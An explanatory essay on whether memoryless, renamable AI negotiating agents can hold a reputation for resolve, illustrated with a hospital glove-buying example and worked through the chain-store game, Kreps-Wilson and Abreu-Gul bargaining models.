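# Reputation and resolve when AI negotiators have no lasting memory or identity

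## What a reputation for resolve needs

A reputation for resolve is the expectation, based on a party's past behavior, that it will stand firm in a negotiation even when it loses something by doing so. Unions, firms and governments have all built such reputations by enduring strikes or walking away from tolerable deals so that the next opponent would take them seriously. People and firms are now starting to let AI agents bargain for them. Many of these agents begin each negotiation with no memory of the last one and under names that their owners can replace, so it is unclear whether such a reputation can still form, or who would hold it if it did.

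An imaginary hospital group buys 10,000 boxes of gloves a week through an AI agent. Last week the agent told a supplier that it would pay at most $4.40 a box. The supplier held out for $5.00, so the agent broke off the talks and bought the gloves elsewhere for $5.20, which cost the hospital group $2,000 more than giving in would have. This week the supplier is negotiating with what is, in one sense, the same agent, since it is the same AI model with the same instructions, working for the same hospital group. But it is a new instance, a separate running copy whose conversation contains nothing from last week's. The supplier's sales manager still has last week's messages and has to decide whether to expect the buyer to walk out again.

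### Firmness, credibility and honesty

The hospital group is the principal, the party for whom an agent negotiates and who bears the result. Resolve is the willingness to stand firm despite the costs, which came to $2,000 last week. Credibility is broader. It is how likely the other side thinks a party is to carry out a threat or promise, whatever the reason. If another supplier had offered the same gloves at $4.30, even a buyer with no past could have credibly threatened to walk away, because doing so would have saved money. Reputation matters when carrying out a threat would hurt the party that made it, and the other side has to guess whether it will follow through. Scholars of international politics have disputed whether past firmness counts for much even then, although Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*,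 saw the books they reviewed as a step towards consensus that reputation matters.

A reputation for honesty, as distinct from one for resolve, concerns whether a party tells the truth and keeps its promises, for instance whether the hospital group pays its invoices. An honest buyer can still give way every time, and a supplier who knows this will ship on trust and charge $5.00. Another buyer may pay late and misstate its stock levels, yet walk out whenever the price passes $4.40. The two reputations overlap when a party announces a threat, since a party that declares a last offer and then improves it has been both soft and untruthful.

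Most experiments with AI agents measure honesty or cooperation, so it is easy to overlook how resolve differs from them. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) describes a negotiating agent built for a simulated trade game among six countries. The agent keeps a small profile of each opponent, with separate entries for trust, predictability and concession tendency. The entry for concession tendency is close to a reputation for resolve and, on its face, distinct from trust.

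### What "memoryless" means

A large language model, the kind of AI inside these agents, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which developers set during training and conversations don't change. When a message arrives, the software computes a reply from the weights, the message and any text sent with it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls this "stateless". A program that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, sends the whole conversation again with every new message. If last week's instance recalled in its sixth message that it had refused $5.00 in its second, that was only possible because the hospital group's software had just resent the second message. Anthropic is testing an exception in which its servers store the conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request.

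A program can also give an agent a past that never happened. Anthropic lets developers include earlier replies that the model did not write. The hospital group could give this week's instance a transcript in which it walked out on five suppliers in a row. The instance could not check whether this was true, because all it remembers about itself is the text it is given.

Longer memory works on the same principle. Anthropic also runs agents in sessions on its own servers, and by default each session starts fresh. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how a developer can attach a memory store, a folder of text files that the agent reads and, if the developer allows it, writes. Several sessions can share one store, and the developer can correct or delete the files directly. An audit log shows the developer which agent and session a memory came from, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory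 for Claude Managed Agents*. In another design, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the files stay entirely within the developer's own application, which makes the changes the model requests. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, distinguish more generally between what persists in a deployed agent (its stated identity, memory and procedures) and the model that does the reasoning, which the owner can replace.

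"Memoryless" means carrying nothing from one negotiation to the next. It describes how a model is set up, so the same model gains a memory once someone attaches a folder. Forgetting within a negotiation is a separate matter. A model can take in only so much text at once, and developers can have the server summarise the older part of a long conversation. The summary may well omit that the supplier has already lowered its price twice.

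In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew or did. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, define this using information sets, which are groups of positions that the player cannot tell apart. The player has perfect recall if all the positions in each set share the same history of sets the player has visited and actions it has taken. If the player acted differently on the way to two positions it cannot tell apart, it has forgotten something. A player is absentminded if a single run of the game can pass through the same information set more than once, so that the player does not know whether it has been there before. This week's glove buyer is absentminded if it cannot tell from its instructions that there was a previous week.

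Tewolde and colleagues also argue that designers often have reasons to make AI agents forget. Privacy may rule out storing data about individuals, and copies of one agent may act in different places without knowing what the other copies knew a moment earlier.

### How much the agents of 2026 remember

Nie, Guo and colleagues wrote in *Synergy* (2026) that today's agents carry no sense of self from one session to the next, gain no reputation and remain interchangeable copies of a base model. That is a fair description of a bare model, but it was already a poor description of the products most people use.

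OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in April 2024, and a year later added a background process that reviews past chats and records what is useful for new ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a stronger version in 2026, first for paying users in the United States. In one of its examples, a user asks what to buy for an underwater flash, and the reply starts from the camera and lights the user already owns. The memory is selective, and its sources depend on the user's plan and region.

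Shopping agents have also begun to retain customer histories. In May 2026 Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping, which carries a customer's preferences, purchases and conversations across devices and can buy an item when it falls to a target price. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, this context is tied to whichever profile the customer has logged into. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) described the product as part of a wider move from search boxes to software that remembers preferences and eventually makes purchases.

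Nearly all of this is memory about the principal. Amazon's assistant can store details about the customer's dietary needs and pets, which don't help it judge whether a seller will hold a price. The closest thing to a record of firmness is the price history, which shows how a product's price has changed over up to a year. A shopper who sees the same laptop drop by $100 every six weeks learns that it may be worth waiting, though prices also fall for reasons other than a seller giving way.

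Businesses use agents that bargain more directly. Pactum, which automates supplier negotiations, runs agents that seek better payment terms from hundreds or thousands of suppliers at once, starting from the buyer's data on its current terms. Walmart began using Pactum for certain product categories and quickly expanded, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. A record of which suppliers held out last time would be easy to add to such a system, but the companies that sell these systems have little reason to disclose whether they keep one.

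Some research agents already remember their counterparts. The agent that Kong and colleagues built has fixed weights, but between episodes of the game it stores whom it dealt with, on what terms, whether both sides signed and what trade followed. Over 20 successive episodes, its score on an index of economic health rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version without updates between episodes reached 65.2. That version had every kind of update switched off, so the difference can't be attributed to the opponent profiles alone.

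A profile may not be enough by itself. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told bargaining agents what the other side valued. The agents used this in their reasoning early and accurately, but it did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers shaped the final terms more than the parties' actual priorities did. Knowing a party's preferences is different from knowing how firm it is, but a supplier's agent could similarly note that a buyer walks out and then bargain without using that information. The agent in *TradeWar* may avoid some of this problem because it plans from the opponent profile before it writes any message.

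### Three different gaps

Calling an AI negotiator memoryless may mean that it forgets its own past. This week's glove buyer does not know that its predecessor gave up $2,000. It might open at $4.80 and lose whatever the walkout had gained, and it cannot remind the supplier of what happened last time. But the buyer's forgetting does not erase the supplier's expectation, which rests on the supplier's own memory and records.

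An agent may instead forget the counterpart's past, which weakens the counterpart's reputation. A supplier that held at $5.00 and lost a sale gets no credit for its resolve from a buyer that cannot recall the episode. A developer can fix this by giving the buyer a read-only file on suppliers, but if the file contains nothing about the buyer's own conduct, the buyer will still not know its own past.

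The remaining possibility is that others cannot recognise the agent. Suppose the hospital group buys through an online marketplace and its agent appears under a new account each week. The sales manager remembers that a buyer walked out, but she cannot tell that this is the same one. Even a perfect record on the buyer's side would not help, because any buyer could claim to be the one who left. This problem arises when owners can easily drop and replace their agents' names, and registers of agents are one attempt to solve it.

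An agent needs its own memory for self-knowledge, but its reputation depends on what other people remember. Nie and colleagues mention missing self-knowledge and missing reputation together, as if they were one defect.

### Who or what the supplier recognises

Even a supplier who recognises the buyer has to decide whether to hold last week's walkout against the instance, the account, the model version or the principal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved all four. In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees. It ran four independent versions of the market, and the agents made 186 deals in the one whose deals it honoured. The agents posted under labels such as "rowan's agent". Across the four versions, that label covered four instances, all acting for the same principal, Rowan. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's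 strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Nobody told the employees which model they had.

An AI instance ends with its conversation. Nobody will negotiate again with the instance that acted as a glove buyer last week, so a reputation attached only to that instance would be worthless.

An account (a login, a marketplace handle, a company's named purchasing agent) lasts as long as its owner wants. But the owner can put a different model behind it overnight. A supplier would still see the same name, but the agent might behave very differently.

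Conduct may be most consistent at the level of the model version. In *Project Deal*, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35, while an Opus agent asked $60 for the same stone and ended at $65 after several buyers bid. These price differences reflect both firmness and skill, but a counterpart would still want to know which model it faces. However, many principals share a model, so if the hospital group takes losses to make the model look tough, every other buyer who uses it benefits.

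The principal usually lasts longest, and it bears the result. Walmart's suppliers are dealing with Walmart, whichever program writes the messages. But an agent does not always negotiate with its principal's resolve. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000, and whose agent agreed to pay $900. The seller learned that the agent overspends, but nothing about how firm the buyer would have been in person.

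### The four conditions

For a reputation for resolve to form and be worth paying for, four things have to hold:

1. Someone keeps a record of who yielded.
2. A later counterpart can link the record to the party now at the table.
3. Past conduct predicts present conduct.
4. Whoever sets that conduct gains from later bargains.

The same four tests apply to every case that follows, including formal models of bargaining, states that change leaders, and AI agents in simulated crises.

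The counterpart, a marketplace or some third party can keep the record. It need not belong to a person. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, for example, the memory of an AI assistant in a workplace chat belongs to the channel and stays there whoever is using it. The contents of the record matter more than who holds it. Sales ledgers list completed deals, but the most telling event in the glove case was a deal that did not happen. The only trace of it was a string of messages, which the supplier may not have kept.

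Linking the record to the current negotiator requires a name, and it matters which of the four bearers that name refers to. A link to the account is enough only while the same principal, or at least the same policy, is behind the account.

AI agents should be fairly predictable in one respect, because the same weights and instructions should produce broadly similar bargaining from week to week, with no tiredness or change of purchasing manager to alter it. But vendors often replace models, and agents do not always act on written instructions. Zhao and Zhao installed synthetic identities in agents running on three versions of GPT-5.6. When asked directly, the agents could name the identity that came before theirs in all 48 combinations of identity and model. When asked to describe themselves freely, including where they came from, they mentioned it in only one. A written instruction never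 to pay more than $4.40 might likewise fail to guide an agent when a supplier pushes for more, although Zhao and Zhao tested self-description, not bargaining.

The last condition comes down to arithmetic. Walking out cost the hospital group $2,000. Each later week in which the supplier gives way and sells at $4.40 instead of $5.00 saves it $6,000. If the walkout raised the chance of that by *p* in each of *n* later weeks, then it paid for itself when

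6,000 × *p* × *n* > 2,000,

that is, when *p* × *n* exceeds one third. A rise of five percentage points is enough over seven weeks. With no later weeks, no rise is enough.

Walking away from a deal to build a reputation makes financial sense only for a party that both controls when to walk away and collects the later savings. With AI agents, these may be different parties. The hospital group writes the instructions, but the developer trained the model. In *Project Deal*, some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold, on what they paid or, after adjusting for their higher asking prices, on what they received. This is thin evidence from a small pilot among colleagues, in a market that Anthropic had not made especially adversarial. The higher asking prices did raise sale prices, which suggests that agents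 respond more to a specific price than to an instruction about tone. Still, to the extent that training fixes how firm an agent is, the choice belongs to a developer who doesn't receive the hospital group's savings on gloves.

A reputation for resolve does not require its bearer to remember past negotiations. In the glove case, the supplier keeps the record, and the hospital group's name links last week's negotiation to this week's. The model and instructions are unchanged, so this week's conduct resembles last week's, and the hospital group keeps any saving. An instance with no memory of last week can still walk out at $4.41 because its instructions require it, and the sales manager would be right to expect that.

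Memory can help an agent behave consistently, but a fixed rule can do the same. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a forgetful penalty taker. She chooses a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice, and she can score only if the two choices match. If she picks at random each time, they differ half the time. Always choosing left solves this, but an observant goalkeeper will learn where to dive. That predictability ruins the penalty taker's chances but helps a hard bargainer, who wants the other side to know what to expect.

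## The chain store: firmness remembered and forgotten

A chain of shops operates in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can either share the trade or start a price war that costs both of them money. The economist Reinhard Selten published this game in 1978, and it is still the simplest setting in which to ask when a reputation for resolve pays. Game theorists call the chain the incumbent, the rivals entrants and the towns markets. In each market the payoffs are:

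| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent yields | 0.5 | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the incumbent fights | -0.5 | -1 |

The hospital group that buys gloves is in the incumbent's position. A supplier that holds out for $5.00 is like a rival that enters the market. The hospital group yields if it pays that price and fights if it walks away.

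### Why the threat unravels

With only one market, the incumbent has no reason to fight. Once the rival has opened its shop, the incumbent gets 0 by yielding and -1 by fighting, so it yields. The rival expects this and enters the market.

Selten showed that if everyone is rational and everyone knows it, the incumbent won't fight in any of the 20 markets, even though an early price war costs it 1 and each later rival scared away would be worth 2. In the last market, the incumbent has no later rivals to deter, so it yields whatever happened before. Fighting in the second-to-last market therefore can't change what happens in the last one, so the incumbent yields there too. The same argument applies to each earlier market, back to the first. All 20 rivals enter and the incumbent earns nothing.

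Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how odd it is that an entrant that has watched the incumbent fight every previous rival must still expect it to yield, because the theory gives past conduct no bearing on future conduct. They add that Selten himself thought it more natural for the incumbent to fight early on and share only near the end, which is why he called the result a paradox. Three of the four conditions for a reputation are met: the record exists, everybody can link it to the incumbent, and the incumbent would keep the gains. The missing condition is that past conduct predicts present conduct.

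### A one-in-ten doubt

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) supplied that condition by making the entrants slightly unsure which type of incumbent they face. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the incumbent is stubborn and fights every entrant whatever the cost, and a 90% chance that it is an ordinary incumbent with the payoffs above. Each entrant sees everything that happened in earlier markets and revises these probabilities.

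In the last market, an ordinary incumbent yields, so the entrant stays out only if it thinks the incumbent is more likely than not to be stubborn. With two markets left, an ordinary incumbent has a reason to fight, because fighting might persuade the last entrant that it is stubborn. But if ordinary incumbents always fought, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight, so it would still put the chance of stubbornness at 10% and would enter. In equilibrium, therefore, an ordinary incumbent fights only some of the time, at a rate that raises the last entrant's estimate to 50% after a fight.

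Let *p* be the chance that the incumbent is stubborn, as the entrants see it. By Bayes' rule, their belief after a fight is *p* divided by the total probability of a fight, counting both types. For the result to be one half, the total probability has to be 2*p*. The entrant with two markets left stays out if a fight is more likely than not, which means if 2*p* is above 0.5, or *p* above 0.25. With three markets left, a fight needs to raise the belief only to 0.25, so the total probability of a fight is 4*p*, and the entrant stays out if *p* is above 0.125. Every additional market halves the threshold. With *n* markets left, counting the current one, the entrant stays out when

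*p* > 0.5ⁿ.

The threshold is 6.25% for *n* = 4 and 12.5% for *n* = 3. A suspicion of 10% therefore keeps out the first 17 entrants, until three markets remain, and the incumbent collects 34.

The last three markets are less predictable. With three markets left, the entrant comes in, and an ordinary incumbent fights it one time in three. If the incumbent yields, everyone knows it is ordinary, and the remaining two rivals enter as well. If it fights, the suspicion rises to 25%, which leaves the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. That entrant stays out half the time, just often enough to make up for the incumbent's loss from fighting. An ordinary incumbent's expected payoff from these three markets is zero, so its expected total is 34.

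No rival enters the first 17 markets, so there are no price wars. The rivals begin with a 10% suspicion that the incumbent is stubborn, and that suspicion stays at 10% because they learn nothing from a market that nobody enters. They stay out because they know the incumbent would fight to protect the suspicion. With five or more markets left, even an ordinary incumbent would be certain to fight. A much smaller suspicion has nearly the same effect, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is stubborn is enough to deter an entrant when ten markets are left.

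This reputation is also very fragile. After a single surrender, the entrants conclude that the incumbent is ordinary, and they ignore any later fight. Kreps and Wilson accept the charge that they "loaded the deck" here, since a reputation that is easily lost is worth more effort to protect. They also have to assume that entrants never take a fight as a sign of weakness. Without that assumption, the game has other equilibria, including one in which even a stubborn incumbent lets a rival in because fighting would make it look ordinary.

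### Where the doubt comes from

Kreps and Wilson's stubborn incumbent has unusual payoffs, so it does better in the short run by fighting. Milgrom and Roberts instead assume that every incumbent loses money in a price war, but that entrants see a small chance that the one they face is following a simple rule, such as "always fight". Milgrom and Roberts mention several reasons why entrants might think so. A firm's decisions are made jointly by many people and need not maximise anything. The firm may also have bound itself in advance, or it may be playing a larger game that the entrants can't see.

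An AI agent could plausibly have such a rule. The hospital group's instructions may forbid any price above $4.40, and the supplier cannot read them. Even if only a few buyers' agents have such a limit, their existence makes it worthwhile for the others to act as if they had one.

The doubt can be extremely small. In Milgrom and Roberts' version, entrants differ in how much they would earn elsewhere. On a scale where an entrant earns 0 if it meets a price war and 1 if it enters unopposed, suppose every entrant could earn at least 0.75 by staying out. If entrants see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent follows the "always fight" rule, an incumbent that always fights will face at most four entries, however many markets there are. If they see a one-in-a-billion chance, the limit is 14.

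An incumbent can deter entrants even if they all know that it is ordinary, as long as this isn't common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, there are two entrants, a fight costs the incumbent 0.2, and keeping a rival out is worth 1. Both entrants know that the incumbent isn't a predator, but the incumbent sees only a one-half chance that the second entrant knows. Fighting the first entrant would therefore bring it 0.8 or -0.2 with equal probability, an average of 0.3, while yielding would bring 0. The incumbent would fight, and the first entrant, who can work this out, stays away. Similarly, a buyer whose agent's instructions leaked to one supplier might have reason to keep walking out until it was sure that every supplier had read them.

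The weakness of this approach is that its result depends on which doubt the theorist puts in. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever enough choice could produce almost any outcome, and they conceded that game theory provides no basis for choosing. The 10% has to come from outside the model, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it for human firms. A marketplace could at least count how many AI agents ever move from a stated limit, although their owners would then have a reason to influence the count.

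Deterrence also depends on how patient the incumbent is. If the incumbent in this example values a payoff in the next market at less than a third of the same payoff now, it yields to the first firm that enters. If it values the later payoff at more than half, deterrence works as described. Between a third and a half, deterrence still works while many markets remain. Milgrom and Roberts conclude more generally that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, which was also true of the weekly glove purchases.

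Milgrom and Roberts cite real cases, including shipping lines that sent "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers and the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was established. Those price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York. But it is hard to show that a firm cut its prices to frighten later rivals rather than to beat the current one. The theory also predicts that such evidence will be scarce, because firms rarely have to carry out a threat that works.

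### When the incumbent forgets

Imagine now that a new instance of an AI model runs the incumbent's side in each market and remembers nothing of the earlier ones. This need not cost the incumbent anything. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium the right move depends only on how many markets are left, whether the current rival has entered and how likely the entrants think it is that the incumbent is stubborn. That belief follows from moves that everyone saw. An instance that can read a public list of past entries and responses can work out the belief as well as any entrant can, and so play exactly as an incumbent with a perfect memory would. (If keeping a rival out were worth less than a price war costs, the instance would also need the details of the last few rounds, but those are public as well.)

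Suppose the instance can't read even that list, and its owner instructs it to fight every entrant. If entrants still think there is a 10% chance that it is stubborn, it collects 34 from the first 17 markets, like any other incumbent. Its only mistake is in the last market, where fighting serves no purpose and the final rival enters three times out of four. Its expected total is 33.25. An incumbent with no memory thus earns about 98% of what one with perfect memory would, if it has the right rule.

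The rule performs badly once an instance has broken it. Suppose an earlier instance yielded with ten markets left, perhaps because a rival persuaded it to. The nine remaining entrants all know this and enter. An instance that could see the record would share each market for a payoff of 0, but one that can't see it fights all nine entrants and loses 9 without deterring any of them.

Caring only about the present is a greater danger than forgetting. An instance that seeks only the best result in the current negotiation will yield to the first rival that enters, even with the full record in front of it, because yielding earns 0 and fighting earns -1. The incumbent earns its 34 only if whoever decides how it acts also counts the later markets.

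### When the entrants forget

Suppose instead that the incumbent remembers everything but no entrant can see what happened in earlier markets. An ordinary incumbent then has no reason to fight, because no later entrant will find out. Each entrant faces a 10% chance of meeting a stubborn type and a 90% chance of meeting no resistance, so the expected value of entering is 0.9 × 0.5 - 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. All 20 enter, and the ordinary incumbent earns 0 instead of 34. Without a record to consult, entrants would stay out only if they thought the incumbent was more likely than not to be stubborn.

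An entrant gains nothing if it is the only one that forgets. Suppose the entrant with 12 markets left knows nothing of the first eight, while every later entrant sees the full history. If it enters, an ordinary incumbent will fight, because fighting loses 1 now but keeps a reputation worth 16 in the remaining 11 markets, while yielding earns 0 from then on. Forgetting can even hurt the entrant. If the incumbent had already yielded in one of the first eight markets, every other entrant would know it was safe to enter, but the forgetful one would stay out and miss a payoff of 0.5.

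In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study what players could achieve if they could commit to forgetting. They imagine doing this with a pill, and think AI agents could do it in practice with secure hardware. One of their examples is the same situation with a mafia as the incumbent. The mafia extorts a different business each day. The owner offers a large or a small payment, and the mafia either accepts it or kills him. Owners suspect that the mafia may be reckless, meaning that it kills anyone who offers too little. A rational mafia would prefer a small payment to a murder, but it copies the reckless type because newspapers report the murders and gossip spreads news of the payments. The owners therefore pay the large sum, and the mafia doesn't need to kill anybody.

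An owner who takes the amnesia pill alone still faces a gang that wants to intimidate the next owner, so a small offer would get him killed. But if all the owners take it together and the gang sees them do so, killing one owner no longer intimidates the others. In the new equilibrium, each owner makes a small offer and the gang accepts. This requires reckless gangs to be rare, because a reckless gang would still kill an owner who made a small offer.

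The owners would also have to stop reading the newspaper, so that they don't learn how the mafia treats its later victims. In the chain store, the first of the 20 entrants has no past to look at but stays out anyway, because 19 others will see how the incumbent treats it. Erasing the record once would only put the later entrants in the same position.

AI agents could cause this kind of collective forgetting without anyone planning it. If every glove supplier sold through agents that started each negotiation afresh, and no supplier kept the messages, the hospital group's $2,000 walkout would influence nobody. A single supplier that switched to an agent without memory would not be protected from such walkouts, because the buyer would still want to show the other suppliers that it is firm.

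### Patient players and long records

Selten's argument requires a last market. If there is always another one, an ordinary incumbent can deter rivals even when everyone knows it is ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts give an equilibrium in which entrants stay out as long as the incumbent has never yielded and always enter once it has. Fighting then costs the incumbent 1 and protects 2 in every later market, which is worthwhile if it values the next market at least a third as much as the current one.

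Many other patterns are equally stable. In one, the incumbent always yields and every rival enters. In another, a patient incumbent lets rivals into, for example, every hundredth market and would fight in all the others. These patterns illustrate the folk theorem, a family of results about games with no known end. If the players are patient enough and can see what the others do, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The theorem applies to both firmness and cooperation, so it doesn't predict which will emerge.

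Standard versions also let players respond to everything that has happened in the game. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) treats this as unrealistic for learning algorithms and lets each player use only a fixed number of recent periods. The paper is about collusion, in which sellers cooperate at their customers' expense, so it doesn't bear directly on resolve.

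A small doubt about the incumbent's type narrows the possibilities again. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) consider one long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once and see all earlier play. They assume some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, its payoff in every equilibrium is at least close to what it would get by publicly committing to that action. For the chain store, that payoff is nearly 2 per market.

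The reason is that a determined player can surprise its opponents only a limited number of times. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half, so each time the incumbent fights, entrants' estimate of the chance that it is stubborn at least doubles. Three fights raise an estimate of 10% to 80% or more, and after that nobody enters. When many markets remain, the losses from three price wars are small compared with the profits from keeping entrants out of the rest.

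This result covers resolve as well as honesty, because the preferred action can be anything from fighting rivals to selling good products. Fudenberg and Levine proved it for games in which both sides move at once. They warn that it needs modifying for other games, because opponents may not be able to tell different strategies apart. In the chain store game, for example, a rival that stays out never learns what the incumbent would have done. This doesn't hurt the incumbent, which wants rivals to stay out, but it would be a serious problem for an honest seller whose customers never buy from it.

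### Noisy, short and erasable records

Suppliers don't always know whether a buyer left because it was standing firm, because its budget ran out or because its software failed. In 2004 Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed that an ordinary player's reputation eventually fades if opponents see only noisy evidence of its conduct. Once they are nearly convinced that it always stands firm, they attribute an occasional lapse to chance, so the player can lapse with little harm to its reputation. The lapses add up, and over a long enough time the opponents learn that it doesn't always stand firm. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's payoff bound, which is measured from the start of the game, because a patient player can earn a great deal before its reputation fades. The reasoning applies to firmness as well as to honesty, but it requires a steady flow of evidence about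 conduct, which successful deterrence does not provide.

Other work limits how far back opponents can look. Its standard example is product quality, so the results concern honesty more than resolve. In a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, each new customer sees only the seller's last few actions. The seller builds up trust, exploits it, waits for the bad behaviour to drop off the record and starts again. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, explains that a patient seller in their model can be sure of the full value of a good reputation only if the record is long enough. The length required depends on how likely customers initially think it is that the seller is committed to good service.

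Pei then shows that under different assumptions a record of one period is enough. Customers see how often the seller made an effort in its last *K* sales but not in what order, much as eBay has shown counts of good and bad ratings over six months. Effort costs the seller something, but less when the customer is trusting. Under these assumptions the seller never gains by skipping the effort and later rebuilding its reputation, so a clean record is good evidence that the next sale will go well.

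A longer record can make conduct worse. Suppose customers buy the premium product as long as they expect good service at least 80% of the time. If they can see the last ten sales, a seller that cheats in exactly one of every ten still looks reliable enough for them to keep buying. If they see only the last four, a single lapse means the seller may be cheating a quarter of the time, and they stop trusting it. In this example, a patient seller behaves well almost all the time if the record covers fewer than five sales, but with five or more there are equilibria in which it regularly cheats.

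Small differences in what customers see can reverse the result. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) examines customers who learn mainly by watching what other customers do. Even if they also see a limited number of the seller's past actions, they may learn so slowly that the seller gains little from a good reputation.

None of this work on short records settles what would happen in the chain store. In Pei's quality models, later customers can find out how well the seller performed even if the current customer didn't trust it. But firmness that deters every challenge doesn't show up in the record. If the hospital group frightens its suppliers so thoroughly that for five weeks none of them holds out, a record of those weeks shows five ordinary purchases at $4.40. It would look the same if the buyer were soft and nobody had tested it. A record meant to support resolve therefore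 has to reach back to the last real confrontation, however long ago that was.

Owners may also be able to edit the record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) models a firm that can delete evidence of individual sales for less than it costs to provide good quality. He cites a finding that 99.3% of eBay reviews are positive even though many buyers are dissatisfied, which suggests that bad reviews tend to disappear. Customers in the model see the remaining records but not how many were deleted. A clean record is therefore weak evidence by itself, and only its length distinguishes an honest firm from one that deletes records.

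This makes a reputation so slow to build that the effort cancels out the gains. If firms last long enough, one that can cheat and delete records earns, on average, close to what it would if customers never trusted it, even when most firms are honest. Pei proved this for quality, but a buyer that could delete the weeks in which it gave way would create a similar suspicion, because suppliers who saw a perfect series of walkouts would wonder what was missing. Deleting everything by taking a new name raises further problems, which registers of agents are meant to address.

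### Players without names

In separate work, Michihiro Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 studied communities whose members meet at random and don't recognise each other. At each meeting they play the prisoner's dilemma, in which both do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Cooperation can still survive if everyone who meets a cheat starts to cheat as well. The cheating spreads until it comes back to the person who began it, so a patient member of a community that isn't too large prefers not to begin. Ellison extended Kandori's result to a wider range of payoffs.

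These theorems concern cooperation and have no obvious counterpart for resolve. If an anonymous buyer walks out, the supplier may become more careful with every buyer it meets afterwards. As with buyers who share an AI model, one buyer gives up a deal and all of them benefit.

In the chain store, a small chance that the incumbent never gives way is worth 34 to it. Stubborn types can do harm in an anonymous community, however. Pei describes a 2020 result by Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky, who showed that in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that some members are committed to bad behaviour can push everyone's payoff down almost to the minimum in every equilibrium.

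## Two stubborn hagglers: how forgetting can strengthen a bargainer

In the chain-store game, only the incumbent has a reputation to protect, because each entrant makes one decision and leaves. When two parties haggle over a price, both gain by seeming stubborn. Abreu and Gul (2000) built the standard model of this contest in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Levin (2006), in lecture notes with the same title, explains that when both sides can build a reputation, neither wants to show that it is ordinary, since that "basically means admitting defeat". Each waits for the other to give in, and the delay leaves both worse off.

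A bargainer in this position can gain by forgetting how long the current negotiation has lasted, which is different from forgetting earlier negotiations.

### The price of a rug

Schlegel and Sun illustrate the model with a rug in a bazaar. The buyer would pay up to $12,000 and the seller would accept as little as $2,000, so a sale creates $10,000 for them to divide. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is stubborn and will never move.

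The haggling ends when one of them accepts the other's price. If the buyer gives in, she gains $2,000 and the seller gains $8,000. If the seller gives in, the gains are reversed. Each is therefore $6,000 better off if the other gives in.

Suppose also that a deal loses 3% of its remaining value to both of them with every minute of haggling. If the buyer waits one more minute before giving in, she delays a gain of $2,000, which costs her $60. In return, the seller might give in during that minute, which would be worth an extra $6,000 to her. The two balance if the chance of that is 1%. If it were higher she would wait, and if it were lower she would give in now. The same goes for the seller, so in equilibrium each gives in at a rate of 1% a minute. More generally, if both sides demand a share α of the surplus and lose value at a rate *r*, each gives in at the rate

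λ = *r*(1 − α) / (2α − 1).

Here α is 0.8 and *r* is 3%.

Only ordinary players ever give in, so the longer someone holds out, the more likely they are to be stubborn. Their opponent's suspicion that they are stubborn starts at 10% and doubles every 69 minutes, reaching 80% after about three and a half hours. It reaches 100% at 230 minutes, because by then every ordinary player has given in. For an initial suspicion π, this takes ln(1/π)/λ. Suspicion of both players must reach 100% at the same time. If it reached 100% for the buyer first, an ordinary seller would surrender at once. An ordinary buyer would foresee this and stop giving in just beforehand, which would break the steady rate. Abreu and Gul use this argument to show that the game has only one equilibrium.

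An ordinary buyer expects the same gain whenever she gives in before the end, so her expected gain is the $2,000 she would get by giving in immediately. The seller also expects $2,000, so together they expect $4,000 from a rug that could have brought them $10,000. Almost all of the other $6,000 is lost to delay, since they fail to agree only when both are stubborn, which happens one time in a hundred. Half of these negotiations last longer than 35 minutes, by which time the deal has lost about 65% of its value.

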